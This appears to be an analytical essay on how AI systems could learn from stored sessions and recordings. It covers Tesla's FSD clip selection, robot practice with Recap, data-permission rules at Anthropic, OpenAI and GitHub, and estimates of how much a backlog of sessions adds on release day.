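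The example is persuasive partly because the students are beginners. A language model starting an office job has already learned to write, program and read accounts during its training, so it is more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band. She needs the set list, the keys and a warning that the drummer rushes, all of which fit on a page of notes. On this view, notes hold what is particular to one workplace, and general skill comes with each new generation of models. A new model can also use its predecessor's notes, whereas weight changes from live use may be lost, as apparently happened when Cursor replaced Composer 1.5.

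Models can also pass on more to later sessions than a music student can. People can keep only a few things in mind at a time, so they have to practise until a skill becomes automatic. A model can reread several novels' worth of earlier attempts, including mistakes, before each task. A coding agent can also save a working script that every later session runs, whereas a student can't write down her finger movements.

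Continual Learning Bench gives Patel some support. With both models, the agents gained less from rewritten notes than from the full history, although the leaderboard shows a smaller gap for GPT-5.4. Summarising lost useful information, and an agent that works for months has to summarise because its history outgrows its context. But the benchmark's hidden patterns are mostly facts and regularities rather than skills, and the researchers tested no system that learned by changing its weights, so the results can't show that practice would have taught the agents what reading did not.

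Researchers have directly compared text in a model's context with weight updates only on simpler tasks. In the experiments described earlier, a model answered questions on recent disasters about as well with an article in its context as after the best training, and private weight updates took as many sessions as notes to learn a user's preferences. Nobody has run the same comparison on the kind of judgment Patel found missing in his editing work, such as knowing which clip an audience will like. A good editor may be unable to explain how she knows this, so she would have nothing to put in the notes. Examples might work better, as Mowshowitz suggested for Patel's essays. A model could read 500 clips along with each one's view count.

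Developers could also train models to write better notes. After finishing a task, the model would write its notes, and fresh copies would read them and attempt *n* other tasks. The reward for the notes would be

*R* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ* − *λL*

where *sᵢ* is a copy's score on task *i*, *L* is the length of the notes and *λ* sets the penalty for length. Some of the tasks should have nothing to do with the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. The developer would do this training before release, on many kinds of work. A firm that had kept its transcripts could then have the new model rewrite its notes within days, without waiting for new sessions.

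## Cars and robots that learn from recorded operation

A car can keep some lessons as notes. If a driver twice cancels the automatic slowdown at a speed camera, the newest version of Tesla's driving software saves the location and stops slowing down there, according to release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). But notes can't teach a car to avoid a skidding truck or a robot to fold a shirt. Those skills have to go into the model's weights, so Patel's saxophone analogy fits them better than it fits most office work. Recordings of physical work are also much larger than text, and a machine can only practise in real time.

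### A network in place of 300,000 lines of code

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) drives the car while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers used to write its rules by hand, including code for roundabouts. Version 12 replaced the rules for city streets with a single neural network, and it reached ordinary customers in late January 2024, according to 42HOW's *End-to-End*. Sanchez reports in *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta* that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code and that Tesla trained it on millions of video clips.

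The clips came with a record of how human drivers used the wheel and pedals. As with the support assistant, a new way of learning used recordings that a company could already collect. Futu's *特斯拉大裁员后的豪赌!FSD v12价值几何?* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that a million clips were barely enough and two million were slightly better.

The archive held only a small part of what the cars had seen. Each car has seven or eight cameras. The fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years every day, according to Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he said this produces more data than Tesla could ever store. If a clip lasts 30 seconds, three million clips add up to about 2.9 years of driving, or 0.6% of what the fleet now drives in a day.

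### Choosing the clips

A random sample of the fleet's driving would be mostly "boring highway driving", in Elluswamy's words. Tesla therefore uses triggers, programs that save a clip when they detect something worth keeping. Some look for a particular kind of scene, and others look for cases where the software's prediction differed from what happened.

Towards AI reports that in an earlier system, when a driver took over or a car crashed, engineers identified the problem and wrote a trigger to collect similar cases. In one case, cars were braking for vehicles parked at the side of the road, so Tesla searched the fleet for similar scenes and added 14,000 videos to its training set. Elluswamy said the retrained network stopped braking for them, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles.

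The number of examples a fleet can collect is the miles it drives multiplied by how often the event occurs per mile. If a scene turns up once every 100,000 miles, finding 14,000 examples would take 1.4 billion miles. Tesla's customers drove about 670 million miles with FSD switched on in 2023, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026), so the search would have taken about two years at that rate. By late April 2026 they were driving roughly 29 million miles a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), and the same search would have taken about seven weeks. Tesla can also collect clips from cars that people drive themselves, which would shorten both searches.

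If nobody at Tesla had written a trigger for a certain scene, the cars would have driven past it many times without saving it. A better learning method couldn't recover those scenes, so Tesla would have to write the trigger and wait for the cars to record new ones. A chat archive needn't have this gap, because a company can store every word its support staff type and decide years later what to look for.

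Clip selection also determines which habits the network learns. At a demonstration in 2023, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of drivers stop completely at a stop sign. At that rate, a network trained on a random sample would learn to roll through, and collecting 10,000 examples of a proper stop would take two million recorded passes through stop signs. Musk said regulators had insisted that the software obey the sign, so Tesla trained it specially to do so, InsideEVs reported.

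### What drivers got

It is hard to establish how much better the cars drove on the day version 12 arrived. Tesla was not publishing data on how often drivers had to take over, as Fortune noted in October 2024. First impressions also conflicted. 42HOW describes videos by amazed users, but the reviewer in Torque News' *Tesla FSD 12* saw no huge difference from the previous version.

Even if the reviewer was right, a network trained on the archive of recorded clips would have matched, in its first public release, rules that engineers had spent years writing. Drivers would have noticed little change because the new method performed only as well as the old one.

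Tesla owners volunteer their records to a website, and Fortune (2025) considered the resulting figures semi-reliable. In October 2024, they suggested that a car with the latest software could go no more than 125 miles before its driver had to intervene. Three months later, Musk praised crowdsourced data on highway driving as a sign of exponential improvement, though Fortune judged the technology still far from mature enough to drive unsupervised. Such improvement would fit gains that build up over successive versions. But volunteers are not a random sample of drivers, and their records can't show how much of any improvement came from more clips rather than larger networks or better training.

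Tesla began giving version 15 to early testers in November 2026. In the release notes, it claims that the rate of critical interventions improved 25-fold, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Tesla credits the part of the network that interprets camera images, which was trained on millions of internet videos so that it would learn more from each example. Version 15 also has about ten times as many weights as earlier versions. If the claim holds up, the improvement came largely from a network that learns better rather than from extra miles of driving.

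In December 2026 Musk told shareholders that supervised FSD was seven times safer than manual driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026). This compares a person supervising the software with a person driving alone, so it doesn't show how safely the software would drive unsupervised. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, so the two sets of miles may cover different roads and weather.

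### Ten billion miles and after

Musk has repeatedly estimated how many miles Tesla's software needs before it can drive unsupervised. According to TeslaMagz, the figure was about six billion for years. In January 2026 he raised it to roughly ten billion because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). The long tail is the many situations that are each very rare but together common enough to matter.

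Customers passed ten billion miles by early May. By late November they had reached 18 billion, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. In October, however, Tesla was still saying only that customers' cars might drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones of its Robotaxi service. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) describes these zones as parts of six metropolitan areas, where the taxis mainly use low-speed routes. Hardware is an obstacle as well as data, since Tesla has told owners of cars with an older computer that it can't support unsupervised driving.

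Rare events help explain why the targets move. An event that happens once in ten million miles turns up about a thousand times in ten billion miles, but one that happens once in a billion miles turns up only about ten times. An event ten times rarer takes ten times the driving to collect the same number of examples. Customers had driven about 756 million miles with FSD by the end of 2023, just before version 12. By November 2026 the fleet was covering that distance in less than three weeks. A backlog of recorded miles that looks large on release day can soon become a small part of the total if use of the product keeps growing.

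Showing that a car is safe also takes new miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without an incident, the highest incident rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / *n* per mile.

Tesla said its unsupervised taxis had had no notable incidents by July 2026, when they had driven 380,000 miles. Taken at face value, this shows that such incidents happen less often than about once in 127,000 miles. Waymo, a rival taxi service, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver by September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Even if a car learned everything it needed from recordings on its first day, its makers would still need months of driving to prove that it had.

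Tesla tries to shorten the wait with a simulator, a neural network that generates what all eight cameras would show after a given steering or braking action. It can replay an old failure with a newer version of the software driving. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car had passed too close to a pedestrian, and the newer software started to move aside much earlier. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, such as by making another car cut across. The simulator can learn from any driving, good or bad, so it can use the dull footage that teaches the driving network little. It's unclear how realistic the simulator is in rare situations, where it has the fewest recordings, and Elluswamy gave no measurement.

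### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Cars and robots that learn by copying recorded human operators have a problem that grows with the length of the task. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains it for robots. A robot that imitates people will occasionally grip something slightly wrong. This puts it in a situation a little different from any in its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. According to the company, getting a robot to succeed half the time by imitation isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

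Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tried to fix this by adding practice. Its model π∗0.6 controls a pair of robot arms using camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training method, Recap, in *π∗0.6*.

They started with tens of thousands of hours of recordings in which people demonstrated many tasks on many kinds of robot. From these, they trained a second, smaller network called a value function. It looks at a scene and estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for scenes that tend to end in failure. The researchers used it to judge each recorded action by its advantage,

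*A* = −50 + *V*(50 steps later) − *V*(now)

where *V* is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, and −50 is the cost of the 50 steps that have passed. Suppose the robot has 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later the estimate is 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot got ahead of schedule. If the estimate had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30. This lets the software blame a failed insertion on the bad grip that came before it, even though people label only the outcome of the whole attempt.

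The training software then labels each action as positive or negative and trains the robot model on all of them, with the label as part of the input. When the robot works, the software always gives it the positive label. Suppose the recordings of some situation show a straight grip 20% of the time and an angled grip the other 80%, but the straight grip makes up 60% of the actions labelled positive. With the positive label, the robot will use the straight grip about 60% of the time. The researchers can also exaggerate the difference between the robot's behaviour with and without the label. Doubling that difference would raise the straight grip's share to 90%, though strong settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

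The researchers next fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task and let the robot practice it. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. The software always labels these corrections positive. The researchers then retrain both networks on all the data for that task, and they can repeat the cycle. They start each round of training from the original pre-trained model, because the model risked drifting when they continued from the last version.

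### How much practice the robots needed

The table shows the data Amin and colleagues collected and how the results compared with those of the same model after training on demonstrations alone. The robot time is calculated as if every attempt ran to the task's time limit, and it excludes the time people spent resetting the scene.

| Task | Practice attempts | Robot time at most | Result of practice |
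|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 unaided, in two rounds | 33 hours | about 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | 102 hours | successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | 47 hours | successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 unaided, 720 with corrections, in two rounds | 320 hours | successes per hour doubled after the second round |

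The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Physical Intelligence's web page says the espresso success rate more than doubled, which doesn't fit the paper. If failures only halved and ended below 10%, the robot must already have succeeded about 80% of the time or more. The paper is also inconsistent about the boxes, since an appendix describes the 600 unaided attempts in each round as demonstrations.

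With T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time after the recorded demonstrations, and practice mostly made it faster. On the harder tasks, it still failed often, and a few days or weeks of practice removed about half of the failures. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so a company that stopped after one round would have concluded that practice didn't help.

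Because the method accepts actions from any source, it could keep using attempts by earlier versions of the model. A policy gradient method, of the kind Cursor uses, was trained on the same data from the T-shirt task and did barely better than training on demonstrations alone. This supports the idea that the usable fraction *u* depends heavily on the training method.

Practice is harder to speed up for robots than for coding models, because adding a robot takes hardware, space and someone to reset the shirts, judge the result and sometimes take over. Amin and colleagues used three or four robots for these tasks. A company with a thousand robots in customers' homes could collect attempts much faster if it found another way to judge them.

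### A few old recordings that preserve old skills

Replaying a backlog of recordings can also protect what a robot has already learned, as replay did for the language models in Chen's experiments. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) shows that a small part of the replayed recordings provides much of this protection.

Researchers trained simulated robot arms on sequences of ten tasks. In one sequence, the robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and later to put the bowl on a plate. The two tasks looked alike to the model but needed different movements, and after learning the second, the robot began grabbing the bowl when it should have picked up the cheese. In the worst five of the 80 task pairs they examined, learning the newer task cut success on the older one by 20% on average. In the other 75, it did almost no harm.

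To find the recordings that matter, the method first identifies moments in the new task that the current model represents in nearly the same way as moments in old tasks. From these, it picks the moments where the model's predicted action differs most from the action the new task needs. It then retrieves the old recordings most similar to those moments, which the researchers call memory anchors. When they removed the best 10% of anchors from the old data before drawing a sample of 1,000 moments, forgetting increased by a factor of more than 4.5. In some cases, removing 1% was enough to increase forgetting.

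Adding anchors also helped. With one tenth of the sample reserved for them, forgetting fell by 63% on the most conflicting pairs of tasks, though the average over all tasks improved measurably in only one of the four sequences. The researchers also tested a real robot on three similar-looking jars that open clockwise, anticlockwise or with a straight lift. Its final success rate was 1.7 times as high as with a random sample of the same size. The method helped less with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, where it cut forgetting by 22%.

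The longest sequence had ten tasks, so the results may not hold for a robot that keeps learning for years. If they do, developers have a reason to keep old recordings even after a model has learned from them. Which recordings are anchors depends on the next task. Ordinary footage of a robot opening a jar becomes important only when someone wants the robot to open a jar that turns the other way. A developer that saves only unusual events may have deleted that footage by then.

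## Who may train on stored sessions

Physical Intelligence recorded its own robots, so it could keep every attempt and train on all of them. Sessions stored by chatbot and coding-agent companies contain other people's letters, code and accounts. A company needs permission to train on them, and that permission may exclude some customers, some dates or some kinds of learning. In the earlier estimate, a backlog of *S* sessions was worth *u* × *S* / *F* days of fresh work. Only sessions the company is allowed to train on count toward *S*.

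### Anthropic's new consumer terms

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic introduced a setting that lets it train future Claude models on a user's chats and coding sessions. The setting applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to choose. After that, they had to either allow or refuse training to keep using Claude. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, describes training as the default, which users had to opt out of.

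The change did not affect customers on commercial terms. These include companies on Claude for Work, governments, schools and universities, and anyone who uses Claude through its API, the interface that lets other programs call the model.

Anthropic keeps the sessions of users who agree for five years. For those who refuse, it kept its existing 30-day period.

The new setting covers only new or resumed sessions, so most older sessions stayed unavailable for training. Anthropic's *Data policies* rules out training on previous chats with no additional activity. Once a chat is resumed, Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as usable, so a user who reopened a year-old chat to ask one more question presumably made all of it available.

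By the start of December 2026, the stored sessions of users who had agreed went back at most 460 days. If use of Claude had been constant, *S* / *F* would be 460, but use has grown a great deal since 2025, so the real figure must be lower. The stored history can keep getting longer until August 2030, when the first sessions reach the five-year limit.

Refusals have little effect on the timing of gains. If half of all users refuse, a pooled model loses half of its backlog and half of its flow. It has less to learn from, but the backlog still equals the same number of days of new sessions. A start date like Anthropic's cuts only the backlog, so the gains arrive later. Deletion has a similar effect, because users have had longer to delete old sessions than new ones. Anthropic won't use a deleted conversation for future training, but deleting it doesn't remove what a model has already learned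 from it. Someone could delete the lesson if it were in a memory file instead.

### OpenAI and GitHub

OpenAI distinguishes between customers in nearly the same way. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations and on their tasks in its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. It does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API unless the organisation opts in.

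A Claude user's agreement to training covers sessions from then on. When a ChatGPT user opts out, OpenAI stops training on new conversations but can apparently still use the older ones, so it may have years of consumer chats available. It already trains ChatGPT on such conversations, though, so its models may have learned much of what they can from those chats by the usual methods. A sudden gain on the first day of on-the-job learning would have to come from whatever that training missed.

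If users who have opted out of training rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. These conversations are probably a tiny share of the total, but each one includes a signal of how well the reply worked.

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on Copilot sessions from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt, as are students and teachers who get Pro for free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. The data includes which suggestions a programmer accepted or modified, the same kind of signal that Cursor uses to train Tab. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' sessions and said that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages as a result, but it gave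 no figures.

GitHub did not specify whether its change covers sessions from before 24 April. It kept the opt-outs of users who had earlier stopped it from collecting this data for product improvement, so it had probably been storing everyone else's. If the change covers those older sessions, it made a backlog available for training, which Anthropic's did not.

Employers can also block this source. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* tells staff not to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval.

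Even with permission to train on a session, a developer may not get the files the agent was working on. It needs those files to run the task again, which is often the best use of an old session. For example, it could have the complete transcript of an agent fixing a spreadsheet but not the spreadsheet itself. GitHub does not train on stored private code, only on the parts that Copilot processes while someone is using it. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on a Codex user's full environment, meaning the project and the computer set-up around it, and agreeing to share conversations does not turn it on. Anthropic leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user pastes them into the chat.

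### Reusing data under European law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, only for specific, stated purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. A company that stored chats to answer users' questions and now wants to train on them can ask for consent. If it doesn't, it normally has to show that training is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the company's relationship with its users, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and safeguards such as removing names. The company also has to tell users about the new purpose before training begins, and they may have a right to object.

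Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash in 2023 probably didn't expect to help train its successor, and health data gets extra legal protection. A chat may also describe a landlord or colleague who never agreed to have their information used. Fully anonymous data falls outside the law, but long conversations are hard to make anonymous because small details can identify a person even without a name. Anthropic filters or disguises sensitive data before training. Users can ask Anthropic to delete their data, but it warns that this right has limits and that applying a request to its training data is complex.

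Under these rules, training on a backlog of old sessions is harder to justify than training on new ones. A developer can tell new users about the training before they type anything, but it has to contact past users afterward, and some may have closed their accounts.

Under the GDPR, a business customer is usually the controller of its data, meaning it decides what the data is used for. The AI company is a processor and must follow the customer's instructions. It would go beyond that role if it trained a shared model on the customer's chats for its own benefit.

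### Learning for one firm or for everyone

A firm can welcome private learning from its records and forbid pooled learning from the same records. If a support agent learns from the firm's chats which refunds to approve, the firm gets all the benefit. If the supplier puts that lesson into a shared model, the firm's competitors benefit too.

In 2026 HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales and customers, planned to pool business contact details, information about employers and signs of whether emails had reached people, so that all its customers would get better records of potential buyers. It included every account by default. TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, an opinion piece by the head of the data company Data Axle, recounts that HubSpot dropped the plan within days and promised that any later version would be opt-in. Customers had spent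 years cleaning up their contact lists, and they mainly objected to improving their competitors' tools for nothing. Privacy was a lesser concern because HubSpot had ruled out sharing core customer records without permission.

Many older contracts may already permit pooling, even though neither side intended it. National Law Review's *From “Service Improvement” to AI Exploitation* (2026) notes that customers used to let software suppliers use their data to "improve" a service, which then meant things like fixing bugs. Suppliers may now read those clauses as permission to train AI. Some may therefore have a large backlog of stored sessions that their contracts allow them to use, but HubSpot's retreat suggests they would lose customers' trust if they did.

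*When Vendors Add AI* (2026), from the law firm Torkin Manes, advises companies to forbid training on their data without express written consent for each specific use. A firm with that clause could let a vendor train a private model on its data and still refuse to have the data pooled with other customers'. The clause might not cover notes, since writing a memory file doesn't train a model.

A company can fine-tune its own version of an OpenAI model, and by default OpenAI does not use the company's data to improve its other models. But if the company shares data from reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI charges less for running the resulting model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

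By default, Claude Code keeps transcripts on the programmer's computer for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and Anthropic normally keeps commercial sessions for the same period. If a firm's programmers had used Claude Code for two years without changing the setting, the firm would have about one month of sessions for private learning.

Firms accept pooling data when they get something back. Card companies share records of fraud because each gains from the others' cases. Mondaq's *Is It Ever Okay For AI Providers To Train* makes the same case for security software, which detects attacks better when it learns from the threats many customers face. In both cases, the shared data helps protect other firms and gives away little that a competitor could use to win customers.

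### Subsidies and refusals

In August 2026 Patel predicted that if real use becomes the main way models improve, AI companies may subsidise customers who allow training, especially on difficult and economically important work, just as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from firms that refuse. He acknowledged that this prediction glosses over the difference between private and pooled learning. A firm that allows only private learning still becomes dependent on its supplier. The supplier already gains from that dependence, so it would have to pay mainly for pooling.

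Subsidies already exist, but they are small. Since December 2024, OpenAI has given some API customers free use in return for sharing their traffic. They get up to a million tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, or a quarter as much in the lower usage tiers. Enterprise customers can't opt in, so the offer excludes many of the firms whose work Patel thinks would be most valuable.

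In 2025, Anthropic gave organisations that shared their Claude Code sessions for training $0.90 off per million input tokens on its mid-sized Sonnet models, a cut of 30%, according to its *About the Development Partner Program*. A team that sent 100 million such tokens in a month would have saved $90. The discount ran until the end of July 2025, and Anthropic's November 2026 description of the programme listed no discount.

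None of the three companies makes training a condition of using its best models. GitHub told users who opt out that they would keep full use of Copilot's AI features. The closest thing to Patel's threat was a rule Anthropic announced in June 2026. Customers of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, had to let Anthropic store their prompts and responses for 30 days so that it could look for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised not to train on the data. Customers still objected, and a large American utility cancelled its plan to test Fable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

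Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August. In November Anthropic began to let business customers keep the records on their own cloud services. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* adds that customers hold the encryption keys, and that Anthropic's software will occasionally scan the stored data without giving Anthropic access to it. Customers still have to keep 30 days of records, but Anthropic gave up holding them itself. If customers resisted that much over storage, they would probably resist a training requirement more.

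Anthropic could also lose a lot of revenue by turning such customers away. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion, or 83%, of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue. Most of them are presumably on commercial terms that rule out training by default. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of sessions, because free users produce many sessions and no revenue.

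This evidence comes from a time when a firm loses very little by refusing to allow training on its stored sessions, because the models it uses don't learn on the job anyway. Patel's prediction is about a time when refusing would mean going without a model that improves every month. A developer well ahead of its rivals could then demand more than Anthropic managed to in 2026, when customers could turn to OpenAI.

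Even if the pressure worked, it would mostly open up new sessions for training. Anthropic normally deletes commercial sessions after 30 days and stores nothing for customers with zero retention. A firm that agreed to training tomorrow could offer Anthropic about a month of past work, plus any logs it had kept itself.

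## How much could arrive on the first day

Developers can use only the stored sessions they have permission to use. What those sessions contribute on the day on-the-job learning ships also depends on how fast AI use is growing, because fast growth means there are few past sessions compared with those in the months ahead. Nobody has measured how a year's gain would divide between the first day and the rest, so any estimate has to be calculated from assumed numbers, some of which affect the result far more than others.

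### The backlog when use keeps doubling

Suppose use has always doubled every *T* months, and let *F* now stand for the sessions that arrive in a month instead of a day. Adding up every past month gives the backlog:

*S* = *F* × *T* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *T* × *F*

If use doubles every four months, the backlog equals four months divided by ln 2 (about 0.69), or about 5.8 months of work at the current rate, whether the product has been on sale for three years or ten. Half of the backlog dates from the last four months and seven eighths from the last twelve, so most of the recorded sessions come from fairly recent models, which should make them easier to learn from.

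Fast growth also makes the start date for training data matter less. Anthropic can train on consumer sessions only from late August 2025. If use of Claude had doubled every four months, that start date would exclude about 7% of everything users had produced by December 2026. A rule that deletes sessions after 30 days would still exclude about 84%.

After release, new sessions pile up on the same curve. By month *t* their number is

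*N* = *S* × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1)

which equals *S* when *t* = *T*. Four months after release, in other words, the model would have had as much fresh experience as all earlier models had left behind. If only a fraction *u* of the backlog is usable, fresh experience catches up sooner, after *T* × log₂(1 + *u*) months. With *T* at four months, that is about 17 days if *u* is 0.1 and less than two days if *u* is 0.01.

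### A year's gain on three learning curves

Call the backlog 100 units of experience. If use doubles every four months, it doubles three times in the year after release, and the model collects 700 new units. Count those in full, and suppose that performance improves by about the same amount each time experience doubles:

gain = log₂(1 + experience in units)

If the whole backlog is usable, the first day brings a gain of log₂(101), or 6.7. By the end of the year the model has 800 units and a gain of log₂(801), or 9.6, so the first day brings 69% of the year's gain.

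The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of *u* and for two other learning curves, one where gain is proportional to experience and one where it is proportional to the square root of experience, so that four times the experience brings twice the gain.

| Usable fraction *u* | Proportional | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 35% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 12% | 37% |
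| 0.01 | 0.14% | 4% | 11% |

The shape of the curve matters so much because the model learns from the backlog first. On the logarithmic curve, the first 100 units are worth as much as the next 10,000, so whatever the model learns from first accounts for most of the gain. On the proportional curve, the order makes no difference, and 700 new units outweigh 100 old ones. A poor backlog also reduces the first day's share less on the logarithmic curve. When *u* falls from 1 to 0.01, that share shrinks about sixfold, compared with almost ninetyfold on the proportional curve.

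The 69% figure also depends on setting the backlog at 100 units. Returns on the logarithmic curve start to diminish after roughly one unit, so this choice assumes that a hundredth of the backlog is enough to get past the steepest part. With a backlog of 10,000 units, the first day's share would be 82% if the backlog were fully usable and 41% if *u* = 0.01. With a backlog of one unit, the shares would be 32% and 0.5%.

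Suppose one developer's backlog is fully usable and a rival's is worth a hundredth as much. If use keeps doubling, the rival needs about four months to gather the experience that the first developer had on day one, whatever the shape of the curve. But both collect new sessions at a growing rate, so by the end of the year the rival is only about three weeks behind. A good backlog would therefore bring gains sooner without making the model much better in the end, and employers and safety testers would have up to four months less warning.

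### How fast use is really growing

Companies publish figures on the growth in the tokens they process. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives 7 billion tokens a minute for Google's API, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives nearly 32 billion a year later. OpenAI says its API was handling more than 15 billion a minute in March 2026. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives official figures for all of China of just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end.

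| Tokens counted | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products, May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion a month | 480 trillion a month | 2.1 months |
| All Google products, May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion a month | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 4.4 months |
| Google's API, October 2025 to October 2026 | 7 billion a minute | 32 billion a minute | 5.5 months |
| Google's own programmers, March to May 2026 | 0.5 trillion a day | 3 trillion a day | about a month at most |
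| China, all models, during 2025 | 1 trillion a day | 100 trillion a day | 1.8 months |

Four months is a reasonable middle value, but the doubling time is not constant. Google's growth slowed as the numbers got larger, and its API traffic rose only 40% in the three months to October 2026, a rate that would double traffic in about six months. Limited hardware is part of the reason. Pichai (2026) said in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that Google still could not supply all the computing its customers wanted.

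Slower growth makes the backlog more important. If use doubles every six months, the year after release brings 300 new units instead of 700. The first day's share for a fully usable backlog then rises from 69% to 77% on the logarithmic curve, and from 12.5% to 25% on the proportional one. Google can presumably learn from its own staff's coding sessions without asking any customer, and Pichai credited them with helping to improve one of its models. But this use doubles every month, so the backlog equals only about six weeks' work at the current rate.

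The formula for *S* fits Google's published figures well but China's badly. For Google in May 2026 it gives about 20 quadrillion tokens. Filling in the months between the published monthly figures, including those for June and autumn 2025 in The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, gives a total of about 21 quadrillion. For China, the formula implies that a hundredfold rise in a year leaves a backlog of about 79 days of year-end use, but the official total for 2025, 21.1 quadrillion tokens, equals 211 days.

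If growth starts fast and then slows, the backlog is larger than the formula predicts, but that cannot easily explain the whole gap. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) puts China's use at a little over 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June. To reach the official total, daily use would have had to jump to about 100 trillion tokens almost at once and stay there for six months. The official counts more likely cover different things.

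Token counts also overstate how much new experience there is. As The Decoder points out, they measure computing effort more than actual use. An agent rereads its whole session at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the session contains 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 2.5 million, or 25 times as many. Doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the count. Since agents have been taking on longer tasks, experience has probably been growing more slowly than tokens, and *T* should be longer than the table suggests.

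### Reading the backlog

Developers seldom disclose how much text they train on, but large open models released in 2024 were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens before release. Google now processes that many in about three and a half hours, and its 20 quadrillion tokens equal more than 1,300 such training sets. Assuming one pass over 15 trillion tokens takes a month, a pass over all 20 quadrillion would take about 110 years.

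Most of the record is repeated text. Dropping it, at the 25-to-1 ratio in the example, would leave about 800 trillion tokens and cut the time to around four and a half years. To finish in a month, the developer would have to keep only one in fifty of the remaining tokens. On the logarithmic curve, a random fiftieth of a fully usable backlog would give about a quarter of the full first-day gain. A random tenth would give about half but take more than five months. Careful selection, like Tesla's use of triggers to choose driving clips, would do better than a random sample if the developer knew what to look for.

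More computing power shortens all of this. Pichai expects Google's newest training chips to train larger models in weeks instead of months. The chips can work through the old sessions before release, so customers would still see the gains on the first day. But the model misses any sessions that arrive while the training runs. With use doubling every four months, a one-month run leaves out 16% of the sessions that exist on release day, and a five-month run leaves out 58%.

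Cursor's live training has a different limit. The training loop could run much faster on stored sessions, but Cursor's method needs fresh ones. Jackson and colleagues describe a product whose models process trillions of tokens and a loop that takes in billions per cycle. If a cycle uses five billion tokens and lasts about five hours, a trillion tokens would take 200 cycles, or about six weeks.

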